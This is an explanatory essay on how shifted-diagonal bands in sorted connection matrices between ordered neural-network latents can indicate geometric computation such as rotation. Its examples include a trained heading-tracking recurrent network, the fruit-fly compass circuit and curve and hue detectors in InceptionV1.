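# Shifted-diagonal connection patterns between ordered latents as evidence of geometric computation

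## What a sorted connection matrix can show

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms of the quantities it represents and the operations it performs on them. A network turns its input into a series of long lists of numbers called activations. The individual numbers (the neurons) rarely correspond to anything a person could name, so researchers often describe the activations with a sparse dictionary, a large set of learned directions of which only a few are active on any one input. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. A latent may respond to French text or to surnames, for example.

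Some latents come in ordered families. In a network that tracks a compass heading, the dictionary may well contain one latent for headings near north, another for headings around 30°, another for 60°, and so on around the circle. A later layer may have its own family. If both families are sorted by heading and the strength of every connection between them is put in a table, the strong entries sometimes form a band parallel to the main diagonal. For example, the 0° latent may feed the 60° latent, and the 30° latent may feed the 90° latent. This pattern is called a shifted diagonal, and here it looks very much like a rotation by 60°.

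A band by itself is compatible with several quite different networks, and the main difficulty is working out which of them it excludes. It can suggest that the network performs one rotation, which the dictionary has split into dozens of separate connections. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reaches that conclusion about how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, detects the end of a line of text, but it bases the conclusion on more evidence than a band.

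### Latents and tiling

The most common dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct an activation vector x from a few parts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write it as f = σ(W_e x + b_e) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d. The vector f holds the latents' activations, and σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on activity in f, which pushes the autoencoder to use few latents at a time. Each latent has two directions in the network's activation space. Its input direction, a row of W_e, determines when it is active, and its output direction, a column of W_d, is what it contributes to the reconstruction. A transcoder is similar but predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, and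 a crosscoder spans several layers.

This design suits a concept that is either absent or present in some strength. A heading is always present, and it varies in value rather than strength. As the value moves through its range, the activations trace a curve, called the variable's feature manifold, which does not lie along a single direction.

Michaud and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with different numbers of latents on the simplest case, reconstructing points on a unit circle in a plane. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the output directions spread out round the circle and each latent was active on one arc, which was shorter when there were more latents. Covering a manifold with many local latents in this way is called tiling. It happens because of the penalty, which in these runs was the sum of the activations. If the output directions are evenly spaced unit vectors, exactly reconstructing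 a point midway between two neighbours takes a total activation of 1/cos(δ/2), where δ is the angle between the neighbours. This total is 1.41 with 4 latents, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24, and it cannot fall below 1. Adding latents keeps reducing the penalty, though by less each time, so dozens of latents could be added before the loss levelled off.

A large ordered family of latents need not mean that the network has many separate representations of the variable, because the number may reflect the size of the dictionary the researcher trained. But the autoencoders did not tile toy manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the origin, and the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues left open which kind of manifold real networks have.

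Later work on a real model suggests tiling, though with much overlap between latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Llama3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, and examined how each kind represented variables such as years, temperatures and days of the week. In the ideal outcome, called capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the curve, and the same group is active everywhere along it. At the opposite extreme, called shattering, the latents divide the curve into nearly disjoint pieces. They found an intermediate outcome, which they call dilution. The share of variance explained kept growing as they added latents and flattened out only well past the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies, which means that many partly redundant latents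 covered the same parts of the manifold.

Their plots for years also show a problem with sorting latents. A tuning curve gives a latent's average response as a function of the variable, and its peak is the latent's preferred value. Many of the tuning curves for years were smooth local bumps that overlapped their neighbours. But most of the autoencoders also had latents for the last digit of the year, which peaked once every ten years. Such a latent has ten preferred values in a century, so it has no proper place in a sorted list. Dropping it from the matrix leaves out part of how the model represents years, while placing it by its tallest peak adds a stray row.

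### Filling in the matrix

The recipe itself is short. Run the network on inputs for which the variable is known, average each latent's response at each value, and read off the preferred values. Sort the sending family and the receiving family. Then compute, for every sender j and receiver i,

W_ij = r_i · M s_j

where s_j is the sender's output direction, r_i is the receiver's input direction and M is the linear map that carries activations from the one place to the other. Rows stand for receivers and columns for senders.

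M depends on the route between sender and receiver. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. If the sender's output reaches the receiver directly through this stream, M is the identity, and W_ij measures how well that output matches what the receiver responds to. If an attention head carries the information from one position to another, M is the head's OV matrix, the product of weights that determines what the head writes once it attends to a position.

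Where the head attends depends on a different product. Before normalisation, the attention score for a pair of positions is linear in the vector at the attending position (the query side) and linear in the vector at the attended position (the key side). *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) expands the score into a sum over pairs of latents, one from each side. Each pair's coefficient is the product of the two latents' directions through the head's QK matrix. When the latents on both sides are sorted, these coefficients also form a matrix with diagonals and bands. A strong entry means that the head attends when both latents are active, but this product alone does not pass information between them.

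Even for a fixed route, researchers report different kinds of connection strength, and a band means something slightly different in each. W_ij as defined above is a virtual weight, computed from the model's weights alone, so it is the same on every input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute it for a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents write to all later layers, by summing a sender's output directions over the layers in between and taking the inner product with the receiver's input direction. Millions of latents share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair overlaps somewhat, and this interference can produce a large virtual weight between two latents that are never active together. An Anthropic note, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, gives an example from a one-layer transformer, in which the token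 "IN" has its largest direct weight to "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the same model's virtual weights reduced its predictive accuracy by only 0.01 nats. Large weights are often meaningful too (the note describes a latent for Chinese text whose largest weights are to the right characters), but anyone who plots a matrix of virtual weights should expect scattered large weights caused by interference around a real band.

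An attribution edge avoids some of this by measuring the effect on a particular input. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, it is the sender's activation multiplied by the weight linking it to the receiver, with the attention pattern fixed at its values for that input. Pairs that are never active together get no edge, but this creates a selection effect. Suppose a network receives a heading of 30° and somehow arrives at 90°. The latents active on that input are near 30° at the sending end and near 90° at the receiving end, so every edge in the graph lies near an offset of 60°, regardless of the weights between inactive latents. Averaging edges over many headings then produces a tidy band that is partly an artifact of looking only at active pairs. The same goes for virtual weights multiplied by how often the two latents are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use this correction against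 interference, but note that some of the strongest corrected values belong to extremely small weights.

A researcher can also use probes instead of latents. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels. The researcher trains one for each value of the variable and uses its weight vector in place of r_i or s_j. Gurnee and colleagues did this with 150 probes per variable. Because the researcher assigns the probes' preferred values, evenly spaced and as fine as the labels allow, their matrices look much smoother than those of latents. However, a probe's direction only shows that the value can be read from it. The network may write the value along a somewhat different direction, and the next layer may read it along yet another.

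### The patterns

If tuning curves are narrow and the network implements a relation cleanly, each relation has its own picture.

Copying a value puts the strong entries on the main diagonal. Adding a constant moves them to a parallel band whose offset from the main diagonal equals the constant. If the rows are receivers, numbered downwards, a positive shift puts the band below the diagonal. The band wraps around if the variable is circular, but runs off the edge if it is linear, because the highest senders would need receivers beyond the end of the range.

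A comparison fills an area of the matrix. A receiver that responds whenever the value exceeds its threshold takes input from every sender above that threshold, and a family of such receivers forms a triangle. A comparison with a limited reach, such as "a little less than the limit", gives a one-sided band along the diagonal. This band is hard to tell from a small translation, and the matrix alone may not distinguish them. Telling them apart requires checking whether the network uses the result to write a new, larger value or only to register that two values are close.

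Where two values must add up to a constant, the band crosses the main diagonal, running from one of the other two corners toward the other. Ameisen and colleagues show similar stripes in a different kind of figure, which plots a single latent's activity against the two numbers in an addition problem. A diagonal line there also marks a constraint on the sum, but the axes are two inputs, and the plot doesn't show connections.

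For arbitrary associations, such as countries and their capitals, the strong entries are scattered across the matrix. Each row may have one strong entry, but the positions of these entries follow no rule.

In copying, translation and comparison, W_ij depends only on the difference i − j, a property more general than having a band. Such a matrix is shift-only, meaning that every diagonal parallel to the main one holds a single repeated number. Mathematicians call it a Toeplitz matrix when the variable lies on a line and a circulant matrix when it lies on a circle. The fixed-sum pattern is not shift-only, but reversing the order of one family makes it so. Doubling a value gives a band that is not parallel to the main diagonal, and reversing the order of a family does not make it parallel.

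All this assumes that every step along the axis covers the same amount of the variable, but latents are often broader and further apart at larger values. A constant shift then crosses fewer latents at the top of the range than at the bottom, so a band that is straight in units of the variable bends towards the diagonal when the axes count latents. Offsets are therefore best given in the variable's own units, such as degrees, characters or years.

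### Twelve latents on a circle

A small example makes it possible to see exactly what a rotation does to the matrix. Take 12 senders and 12 receivers, numbered 0 to 11, with preferred headings 30° apart. Let their directions be unit vectors in a plane, so that s_j points at an angle of 30° × j and r_i at 30° × i, and let M rotate the plane by 60°. Then M s_j points at 30° × j + 60°. The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which gives

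W_ij = cos(30° × (i − j − 2)).

The matrix is shift-only, with its peak two steps off the diagonal. A lookup table can also implement the same rule, "add two". In the lookup table, the 12 senders have mutually perpendicular directions in a space of at least 12 dimensions, and so do the receivers. M is then a sum of 12 separate terms, each of which maps one sender's direction to the direction of the receiver two places on.

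| Offset i − j (counted round the circle) | Rotation by 60° | Lookup table for "add two" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 and 6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 9 and 7 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 |

Both matrices have their strongest entries on the same diagonal. They differ in rank, the number of independent row patterns from which one can assemble the whole matrix. The addition formula for cosines splits the rotation's entries into

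cos(30° × (i − 2)) cos(30° × j) + sin(30° × (i − 2)) sin(30° × j),

so all 144 of them come from two patterns, and the rank is 2. The rows of the lookup table are all independent, and its rank is 12.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, draw the same contrast for the storage of facts. In what they call associative memory, items have arbitrary, nearly perpendicular vectors, and the weights hold a sum of terms, one for each stored pair. The weight matrix is then the list of pairs in rotated coordinates. In geometric memory, the item vectors carry the structure, and their inner products reproduce the pairs through a factorisation that is typically of low rank. They trained transformers and other sequence models to memorise the edges of a graph. The task did not require a global layout, yet the learned vectors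 reflected distances across the graph, even between items that had never appeared together. They show that the geometry appears even where it is no more succinct than the list of pairs, so a preference for shorter solutions does not explain it, and we cannot use succinctness to decide which of the two designs produced a given band.

A shifted diagonal band shows that the connections follow a regular rule, but it leaves open whether a single map carries out that rule. The band is very strong evidence against arbitrary association. There are 12! ways to pair 12 senders with 12 receivers one to one, and only 12 of them are shifts around the circle, so a random pairing would form a perfect band about once in 40 million tries. But a lookup table for "add two" would form the same band even if the network had learned each entry separately, because the rule the entries record is regular. With the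 months in order, the list "January–March, February–April, March–May" has a shifted diagonal on paper, without any network.

The rotation of the plane is a linear map, and when the latents' directions are perpendicular, so is the lookup table, which is then a single matrix that rigidly moves a 12-dimensional space. The two differ in how much the separate values share. Deleting one of the table's 12 terms removes one answer and leaves the other 11 unchanged. The rotation has no separate term for 30°, since the same four numbers serve every heading, and any damage to them affects many headings at once. Smooth behaviour between the 12 preferred values does not distinguish the two cases. An input at 45° half-activates the latents for 30° and 60°, the table passes this on to the latents for 90° and 120°, and the result reads as 105°, exactly as it would after a rotation.

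The rank of W is a better clue to geometric computation than the band, but low rank can result from the shape of the two families alone. W's rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions that either family spans. If 12 latents tile a circle in a plane, W has rank at most 2 whatever M is, and even a random M can leave a band between two circles. The claim about the network also requires that M turn the sender's curve onto the receiver's, by the right amount, along its whole length.

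### Which curves a linear map can slide

A linear map can shift every point along a curve by the same amount only if the curve has a suitable shape. Let γ(t) be the activation vector at value t. A linear shift by δ is a matrix A such that Aγ(t) = γ(t + δ) for every t. If γ(t) is the pair (cos ωt, sin ωt), the addition formulas show that A is the rotation by the angle ωδ. A longer vector made of several such pairs, each with its own frequency ω, also works, because A can rotate each pair by its own angle ωδ.

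Extra pairs sharpen the band. In the plane, the rotation's entries fall only from 1 to 0.87 at one step from the peak, which hardly singles out a heading. Adding a constant coordinate and a second pair at double the frequency, all at equal strength, changes the entries at zero to six steps from the peak to 1, 0.75, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.05 and 0.2. The band is now narrower, and a faint second one has appeared on the far side of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues call such extra bands ringing, by analogy with signal processing, where they appear whenever someone rebuilds a sharp peak from a few waves. Adding further frequencies at equal strength until all 12 dimensions are in use cancels the extra bands and leaves exactly the lookup table. A real network could fall anywhere from rank 2, the rotation in the plane, to rank 12, the lookup table.

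Most curves do not allow this sliding. To send each of 12 points in a three-dimensional space to the point two places on, A would have to satisfy 36 equations with only 9 adjustable numbers, and there is no solution for points on an arbitrary wiggly loop. In 12 dimensions there are 144 equations and 144 numbers, and a solution exists for any 12 independent points, but it is the lookup table again. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with two constructions of a rippled circle. In the first, simulated points attract their near neighbours and repel the rest, and the tightly curved loops that result generally allow no linear slide. The second starts from many vectors round a circle whose table of mutual similarities is shift-only. Renumbering every point by one is a linear operation that leaves this table unchanged, so it also preserves the table's Fourier components, the sine and cosine waves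 that make it up. Keeping only the strongest few components gives a curve in a few dimensions on which the renumbering still acts as a rotation.

If A exists for every δ, then the weighted sums of γ's coordinates, as functions of t, form a finite-dimensional space that is closed under shifts. *Montel's Theorem and subspaces of distributions which are $\Delta^m$-invariant* (2013) restates a theorem of P. M. Anselone and J. Korevaar that if the functions in such a space are continuous, they must solve linear differential equations with constant coefficients. The solutions are sines and cosines, exponentials, polynomials, and products of them. Checking two shifts is enough if their ratio is irrational. A single shift allows more functions, which matters in practice because an individual connection matrix tests only one shift.

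Polynomials and exponentials are on that list, but they are less suited than circles to producing a band. A matrix can shift a position on a straight line with coordinates (1, t) by adding δ to t. However, the inner product of two positions on a line through the origin is their product, which, as Gurnee and colleagues observe, grows as either value grows and has no peak where the two match, so no band appears. Exponentials and higher polynomials also grow without limit as t increases, whereas networks tend to keep their activation vectors within a modest range of lengths. Over a long enough range, only sines and cosines stay bounded, shift linearly and give an inner product that peaks at a chosen difference.

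Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that a finite-dimensional family of continuous functions closed under both shifting and stretching contains only polynomials. For instance, no linear map of the plane takes (cos t, sin t) to (cos 2t, sin 2t). A network that stores headings on a circle can therefore add 60° with one matrix but needs more than a matrix to double a heading. This is one reason to expect clean bands for fixed additions but not for arithmetic in general.

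Most curves do not produce a shift-only matrix, so why would a network trained on text contain curves that do? *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the text. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so the table of co-occurrences is itself a shift-only matrix, and word vectors fitted to this table inherit its sine and cosine waves. Months form a circle and years a smooth curve. If the vectors have a moderate number of dimensions, the circle survives even when every sentence that mentions two months is deleted, because other words carry the same seasonal pattern. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to many other kinds of symmetry, with sines and cosines as the special case in which the items form a cycle.

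This explains why a linear shift would be available to a language model. It also means that the circle of months would be there in a model that had never learned to add anything to a month, so finding the circle, even with a family of latents tiled around it, does not show that any weight matrix rotates it.

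## A recurrent network that tracks heading

To update a heading as an animal turns, a network needs both a circle of headings and a way to move activity around it. Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, trained a small network to do this and then examined its connections. This case is simpler than any involving a language model because it needs no dictionary. The members of the ordered families are the network's 100 units, and the connection from one unit to another is a single trained weight. The connection matrix is therefore the network's weight matrix with its rows and columns reordered.

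Cueva and colleagues chose heading because neuroscientists already knew a good deal about how rats and fruit flies track it. Both animals have neurons that fire most when the animal faces a particular direction, and others that respond to the combination of direction and turning. Earlier modellers had designed wiring by hand that would let such neurons update a heading. Cueva and colleagues imposed almost no structure on their network, to see whether training would produce similar wiring.

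### The task and the three classes of unit

The network is recurrent, meaning that its units feed one another in loops, so its activity at one moment helps to determine its activity at the next. Unit i has a total input x_i, and its output r_i is tanh(x_i), or zero if x_i is negative. The input follows

τ dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j W_ij r_j + external input + bias + noise,

where W_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i and τ is 250 milliseconds. Because of the −x_i term, a unit left alone loses nearly all trace of its past input within a second. The network can hold a heading for longer only if its units keep one another active.

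At the start of a trial, the network receives the sine and cosine of the initial heading. After that it receives only the current angular velocity, which is negative for clockwise turns and positive for counterclockwise ones. Its two outputs should equal the sine and cosine of the current heading throughout a trial of 500 steps, or 12.5 seconds. The turns averaged about 100° per second, to roughly match those of rats and flies. Training minimised the squared error of the outputs plus a penalty on high firing rates. The weights started out random, and the only constraint on the wiring was that no unit could connect to itself.

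Twelve of the 100 units were silent. Cueva and colleagues divided the other 88 into three classes by how strongly each unit responded to heading and to angular velocity. Compass units respond to heading and hardly at all to velocity. Shifters also respond to heading, but clockwise shifters are more active during clockwise turns and counterclockwise shifters during counterclockwise turns. Within each class, the preferred headings cover the circle roughly evenly, so the network contains three families of units that can each be ordered by heading.

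Networks trained on fast turns had fewer compass units, and more units that behaved like shifters, than networks trained on slow turns. A unit's preferred heading also changes with velocity, moving in the direction of the turn. The measured offset between two classes therefore depends somewhat on the velocities used to record the tuning curves.

As a control, Cueva and colleagues plotted the responses of the same 100 units before training and found no pronounced joint tuning to heading and velocity. This was worth checking because other researchers had found tuned units in randomly connected networks on a simpler task. The control covers only the tuning curves, but without clear preferred headings there would be no meaningful order in which to sort the untrained weights.

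### The matrix, block by block

Sorting the units by class, and then by preferred heading within each class, divides the weight matrix into nine blocks. The three blocks in which compass units receive input matter most for the heading.

In the block from compass units to compass units, the positive weights lie along the main diagonal. Units with similar preferred headings excite each other, and units that prefer opposite headings inhibit each other. Theorists had proposed this arrangement decades earlier as a way to store a position on a ring. The units near the current heading form a patch of activity, usually called a bump. Local excitation sustains the bump, and inhibition suppresses activity elsewhere. In *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, Cueva, Ardalan and Tsodyks (2021) trained networks to remember two orientations at once and found two sets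 of connections with a similar pattern of local excitation and global inhibition.

A centred band is weaker evidence in a recurrent network than between two separate layers. Units that strongly excite each other tend to be active together, so they tend to acquire similar preferred headings. Sorting the units by preferred heading then places their connections near the diagonal. This process does not as easily produce a band to one side of the diagonal.

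The blocks from shifters to compass units have such bands. A counterclockwise shifter that prefers 90° excites compass units that prefer headings somewhat counterclockwise of 90° and inhibits those on the clockwise side. Clockwise shifters have the opposite pattern. Each block therefore has a shifted diagonal of positive weights on one side of the main diagonal and a band of negative weights on the other, and the two blocks are approximately mirror images.

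To measure the offset, Cueva and colleagues took every connection from one class to another, computed the difference between the sender's and receiver's preferred headings, and plotted the average weight at each difference. Each point on the resulting curve is the average weight along one diagonal of a block. The compass-to-compass curve peaks at a difference of zero and is negative near 180°. The curves for the two shifter classes peak on opposite sides of zero, and the position of each peak is the offset in degrees.

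This plot is much easier to read than a coloured matrix, but the curve alone cannot show that the matrix is shift-only, because averaging along diagonals gives a function of the difference for any matrix. The shaded region, one standard deviation either side of the mean, shows how much the connections vary around the curve. If this spread is small compared with the height of the curve, the same rule holds at every heading. If it is large, the rule holds only on average, and some headings could have quite different connections.

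The curves are also broad. A single clockwise shifter excites many compass units on its clockwise side, whereas a lookup table for "move one step clockwise" would need only one strong connection per shifter. A curve with one wide hump and one wide trough resembles a single cosine wave, which would give the block rank 2, like the rotation of a plane. The shape of the two families can directly explain a low rank in a dictionary, but not here, because each weight can be adjusted separately and the task did not require neighbouring weights to be similar.

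The activity was also close to two-dimensional. In 180 trials without turning, Cueva and colleagues projected the activity of all the units onto its two main directions of variation, which captured 91 per cent of the variance. The activity settled into a ring, and the heading determined its position on the ring. Together with the broad curves, this makes the trained network look much more like the rotation than the lookup table, although individual weights vary around the average and the real matrix is unlikely to have rank exactly 2.

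### How displaced connections move the bump

Suppose the heading is 90° and the animal is still. Compass units that prefer headings near 90° are active and keep each other active. Both classes of shifter also have a bump of activity near 90°. The counterclockwise shifters excite compass units on the counterclockwise side of the compass bump and inhibit those on the clockwise side, and the clockwise shifters do the reverse. The two classes are equally active, so their effects cancel and the compass bump stays where it is.

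When a counterclockwise turn begins, the velocity input makes the counterclockwise shifters more active and the clockwise shifters less active. Compass units on the counterclockwise side of the bump receive extra excitation, and those on the clockwise side receive extra inhibition. The peak moves to, say, 95°. The shifters take their heading from the compass units, so their bumps also move to 95°, and the shifters then push the compass bump towards 100°. This continues until the turn ends and the two classes of shifter are equally active again.

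A simplified version of the network makes the cancellation exact. Let angles increase counterclockwise, let the bump be a cosine wave centred on heading θ, and let the compass-to-compass weights reproduce that wave. Let the shifters' weights follow a sine wave, which is positive on one side of zero and negative on the other. A compass unit that prefers heading φ then receives

cos(φ − θ) + k sin(φ − θ),

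where k is proportional to the activity of the counterclockwise shifters minus that of the clockwise shifters. This sum is again a cosine wave, with its peak at θ + arctan(k). When k is zero the peak stays at θ. Putting the sum into the equation for x_i, and treating the units as linear, gives a bump that keeps its shape and turns at k/τ radians per second. With τ at 250 milliseconds, a turn of 100° per second needs k to be about 0.44, so the shifters' net push has to be a bit under half as strong as the input that the compass units give one another. Real units cannot have negative outputs and they saturate, so the trained network can only approximate this.

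In the example with 12 latents, a band at 60° meant a rotation by 60°, but here the shifters' offset determines which way the bump moves. How far it moves depends on how unequal the two classes' activity is and how long the inequality lasts, so the same weights can handle a turn of 5° or 300°. Some wiring in the fly's brain does work like the 60° example. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* describes a class of neurons, called PFNa, whose projections are displaced so that they rotate the angle of a direction signal by about 45° either way. The matrix alone does not show whether an offset sets the direction of movement or the amount of rotation, because that depends on whether the output feeds back into the input.

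### Removing the connections

Cueva and colleagues tested this account by setting chosen connections to zero while the network was running, first in trials with a constant heading. If the two shifter classes cancel at rest, removing one should leave the other unopposed. As predicted, when they removed the connections from the clockwise shifters to all other units, the bumps in all three classes drifted counterclockwise, and the outputs indicated a counterclockwise turn that had not occurred. Removing the connections from the counterclockwise shifters made the bumps drift clockwise.

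The compass units still held a stable bump when the experimenters removed the connections from both shifter classes. But when they removed the connections from the compass units, all three bumps dissolved into diffuse activity, and the network could no longer output its heading. After they restored the connections, a bump formed again without any external input.

They repeated the shifter lesions during steady turns. Without the clockwise shifters' connections, the network was much worse at turning clockwise, and it turned counterclockwise too fast. The excess speed is particularly good evidence that the two groups of shifters push in opposite directions, because general damage would probably impair turning both ways. Removing the counterclockwise shifters' connections had the opposite effects.

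These results show that the displaced connections belong to a mechanism that moves the heading, which the matrix alone could only suggest. But each lesion removed a class's connections to all units, including the other shifters, so the experiments do not isolate the blocks with the shifted bands. They also do not distinguish a single rotation from a table of separate small steps, because a network with one narrow "next heading" connection per shifter would drift the same way if it lost a whole class. Removing only the shifters that prefer headings near 90° would help distinguish these. A network with narrow wiring should then turn badly over a short range near 90°, while one with broad wiring should have a milder problem over a wider range.

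### The same displacement in the fruit fly

The fruit fly allows a comparison with wiring that no one trained or designed. Its compass neurons, called E-PG neurons, form a ring in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of the brain. The ring has 16 wedges of 22.5° each, and a bump of activity moves around it as the fly turns. Each compass neuron also has a branch in the protocerebral bridge, a handlebar-shaped structure whose left and right halves each receive a copy of the bump. P-EN neurons receive the signal in the bridge and send it back to the ring.

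Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, studied how these return projections could update the heading. P-EN neurons from one half of the bridge project to a neighbouring sector on one side of the wedge that their signal came from, and those from the other half project to a neighbouring sector on the other side. In the numbering of *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, a pair of P-EN neurons with input from position 5 sends output to positions 4 and 6. If the two halves of the bridge are unequally active, the bump should move towards the more strongly excited side, as in the trained network.

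A complete sorted matrix for this circuit came later, from a connectome, a map of neurons and their synapses reconstructed from electron microscope images. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse and colleagues, 2021) orders the neurons by the angular position of their branches in the ring, so the sorting does not depend on measured tuning curves. In the blocks from P-EN neurons to compass neurons, a dotted line marks the diagonal, and the strong connections lie to the side of it.

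The fly's matrix is only approximately shift-only, partly because the neurons are unevenly distributed. Most compartments of the bridge contain three compass neurons, but some contain two or four, and one type of P-EN neuron is twice as numerous in two compartments on each side as in the rest. Hulse and colleagues note that neurons in more crowded compartments often have fewer synapses each, which may even out the totals across compartments.

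The band reflects structure in the wiring that doesn't depend on how the matrix is sorted. In *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes*, Shan and Litwin-Kumar (2025) show the same matrix unsorted, with no visible bands, and then try to recover the order from synapse counts and cell types alone. Their algorithm places each neuron in an abstract space and adjusts the positions until the distances between neurons predict the synapse counts. A separate step then searches those positions for a circle. The compass neurons fall close to one, and sorting them by their place on it brings back the diagonal band. Because the search can choose any order and any viewing angle, it might find rough circles in noise, so they compared their results with random positions. Most cell types in this part of the brain were significantly more circular than the random positions.

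They then allowed a rotation between each pair of cell types and found that the connections between compass neurons and one type of P-EN neuron needed one. To check this, they multiplied the matrix from compass neurons to P-EN neurons by the matrix from P-EN neurons back to compass neurons, which gives the effective connections round the loop. Those connections peaked at displaced headings, while the direct connections among compass neurons peaked where preferred headings matched. The fly therefore has counterparts to the centred and displaced blocks of the trained network.

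Recordings support the proposed function as well as the wiring. Turner-Evans and colleagues recorded from flies walking on a ball and found that P-EN neurons in the right hemisphere became more active during right turns and less active during left turns, while those in the left hemisphere did the reverse. At zero angular velocity, both groups were at about half their maximum response. This resembles the trained network at rest, where the classes push equally in opposite directions. During fast turns, at 150–180° per second, the P-EN bump ran ahead of the compass bump by about 21° in flies with one combination of fluorescent markers, but only about 7° with the markers swapped. Below 30° per second, the two bumps nearly coincided. Stimulating the P-EN neurons also reliably excited the compass neurons.

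### Where the network and the fly differ

Cueva and colleagues describe their comparison with biology as largely qualitative because few detailed measurements were available. The clearest difference is the width of the band. They describe the fly's connections from shifters to compass neurons as one-to-one, though this is not quite exact, since each P-EN neuron covers a 45° sector containing two compass wedges. In the trained network, a single shifter excites many compass units across a wide range of headings. It also inhibits those on the trailing side. No one had observed this inhibition in the fly, so Cueva and colleagues present it as a prediction.

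So the P-EN connections look more like the lookup table, and the trained network's connections more like the rotation, yet both move a heading signal smoothly round a circle. The fly's bump is about 100° wide at half its height, so several neighbouring connections act together even if each one is narrow. Turner-Evans and colleagues modelled the fly circuit with nine P-EN neurons on each side. With so few connections, the simulated bump tended to stick at individual neurons when the turning speed was below about 15° per second. The researchers did not see such sticking in real flies and suggested that noise or other cell types might smooth the movement.

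In the connectome, a class of neurons called Δ7 is a good candidate for some of the smoothing. These neurons receive input from compass neurons across the whole bridge, and Hulse and colleagues found that the strength of this input closely follows a cosine curve. In their simulation, even activity confined to a single compartment became a smooth wave after passing through the Δ7 neurons. The simulation left out nonlinear effects and the many connections among the Δ7 neurons, but it suggests that the fly uses two cell types to do what the trained network does with one set of broad connections. The P-EN band alone would therefore make the fly's circuit seem more like a table of separate steps than it probably is.

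The two systems may also differ in how they hold the bump when the heading is constant. In the trained network, the compass units can do this alone. Turner-Evans and colleagues blocked the output of the fly's P-EN neurons with a temperature-sensitive mutation and found that the compass bump became weaker and more variable. It also often drifted, although their model predicted it would move less. In that model, the compass neurons have no self-sustaining loop, and the displaced connections both maintain the bump and move it. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* presents another model based on the fly's anatomy. It separates the two jobs, as the trained network does, with a symmetric circuit that holds the bump and an asymmetric one that shifts it. The blocking experiment does not show which model is right, because no one knows how much of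 the P-EN output it removed.

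## Curve and hue detectors in an image network

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, learned only to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds, which doesn't require a circle of units as the heading network's task did. Yet *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that its early layers contain many neurons that detect the same thing in different orientations, sizes or colours. For example, ten neurons in layer mixed3b respond to curved lines, and each prefers a different orientation. These ordered families again consist of single neurons, with no dictionary involved.

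The connections between such families repeat as well. If neuron a feeds neuron b with a certain weight, then the rotated version of a feeds the rotated version of b with roughly the same weight. Olah and colleagues express this as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where T is a transformation, such as a quarter turn or a step round the colour wheel, that takes each neuron to its transformed copy. In words, the weight depends on how the two neurons are related and not on which two they are.

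### The same rule by design

InceptionV1 satisfies one version of this rule by construction because it is a convolutional network. It applies the same small grids of weights at every position in an image, so the weight between two neurons depends on how far apart they are. If the image moves to the right, the activity in the next layer also moves right. Mathematicians call this equivariance, meaning that transforming the input gives the same result as transforming the output.

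A group convolution extends this weight sharing to other transformations, such as rotations. *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons* (2020) describes the constraint as tying together all the weights that the transformations map to one another. If 12 senders and 12 receivers are spaced 30° apart, turning both ends of a connection by 30° moves it one place along its diagonal. The matrix therefore has to be shift-only, and the network has 12 numbers to learn instead of 144. *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing* (2017) argues that such weight sharing can produce equivariance to any discrete group of transformations.

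Nobody built weight sharing across orientations or hues into InceptionV1, so training must have produced it. But the rule doesn't determine which diagonals are strong. A matrix that copies an orientation and one that adds 60° both satisfy it, whether the second works by rotating the plane or by using a lookup table. To find out what the connections do to the value, we have to look at how the weight varies with the difference between sender and receiver.

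### From hue to hue

The first of Olah and colleagues' matrices connects two layers of colour detectors, each of which responds to one hue at the centre of its patch of the image and the opposite hue around it. Each detector in the earlier layer excites the detector for the same hue in the later layer, inhibits those for slightly different hues, and has almost no effect on those for very different hues. When both layers' detectors are ordered by hue, the matrix has a positive main diagonal with a negative band on either side.

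This pattern sharpens the signal. Suppose there are 12 hues, with a weight of 1 between matching hues, −0.4 between neighbours and zero elsewhere. An orange patch activates the orange sender at 1 and its red and yellow neighbours at 0.5. The orange receiver then gets 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the red and yellow receivers get 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The neighbours drop from half the strength of the peak to a sixth of it, and the peak stays at orange.

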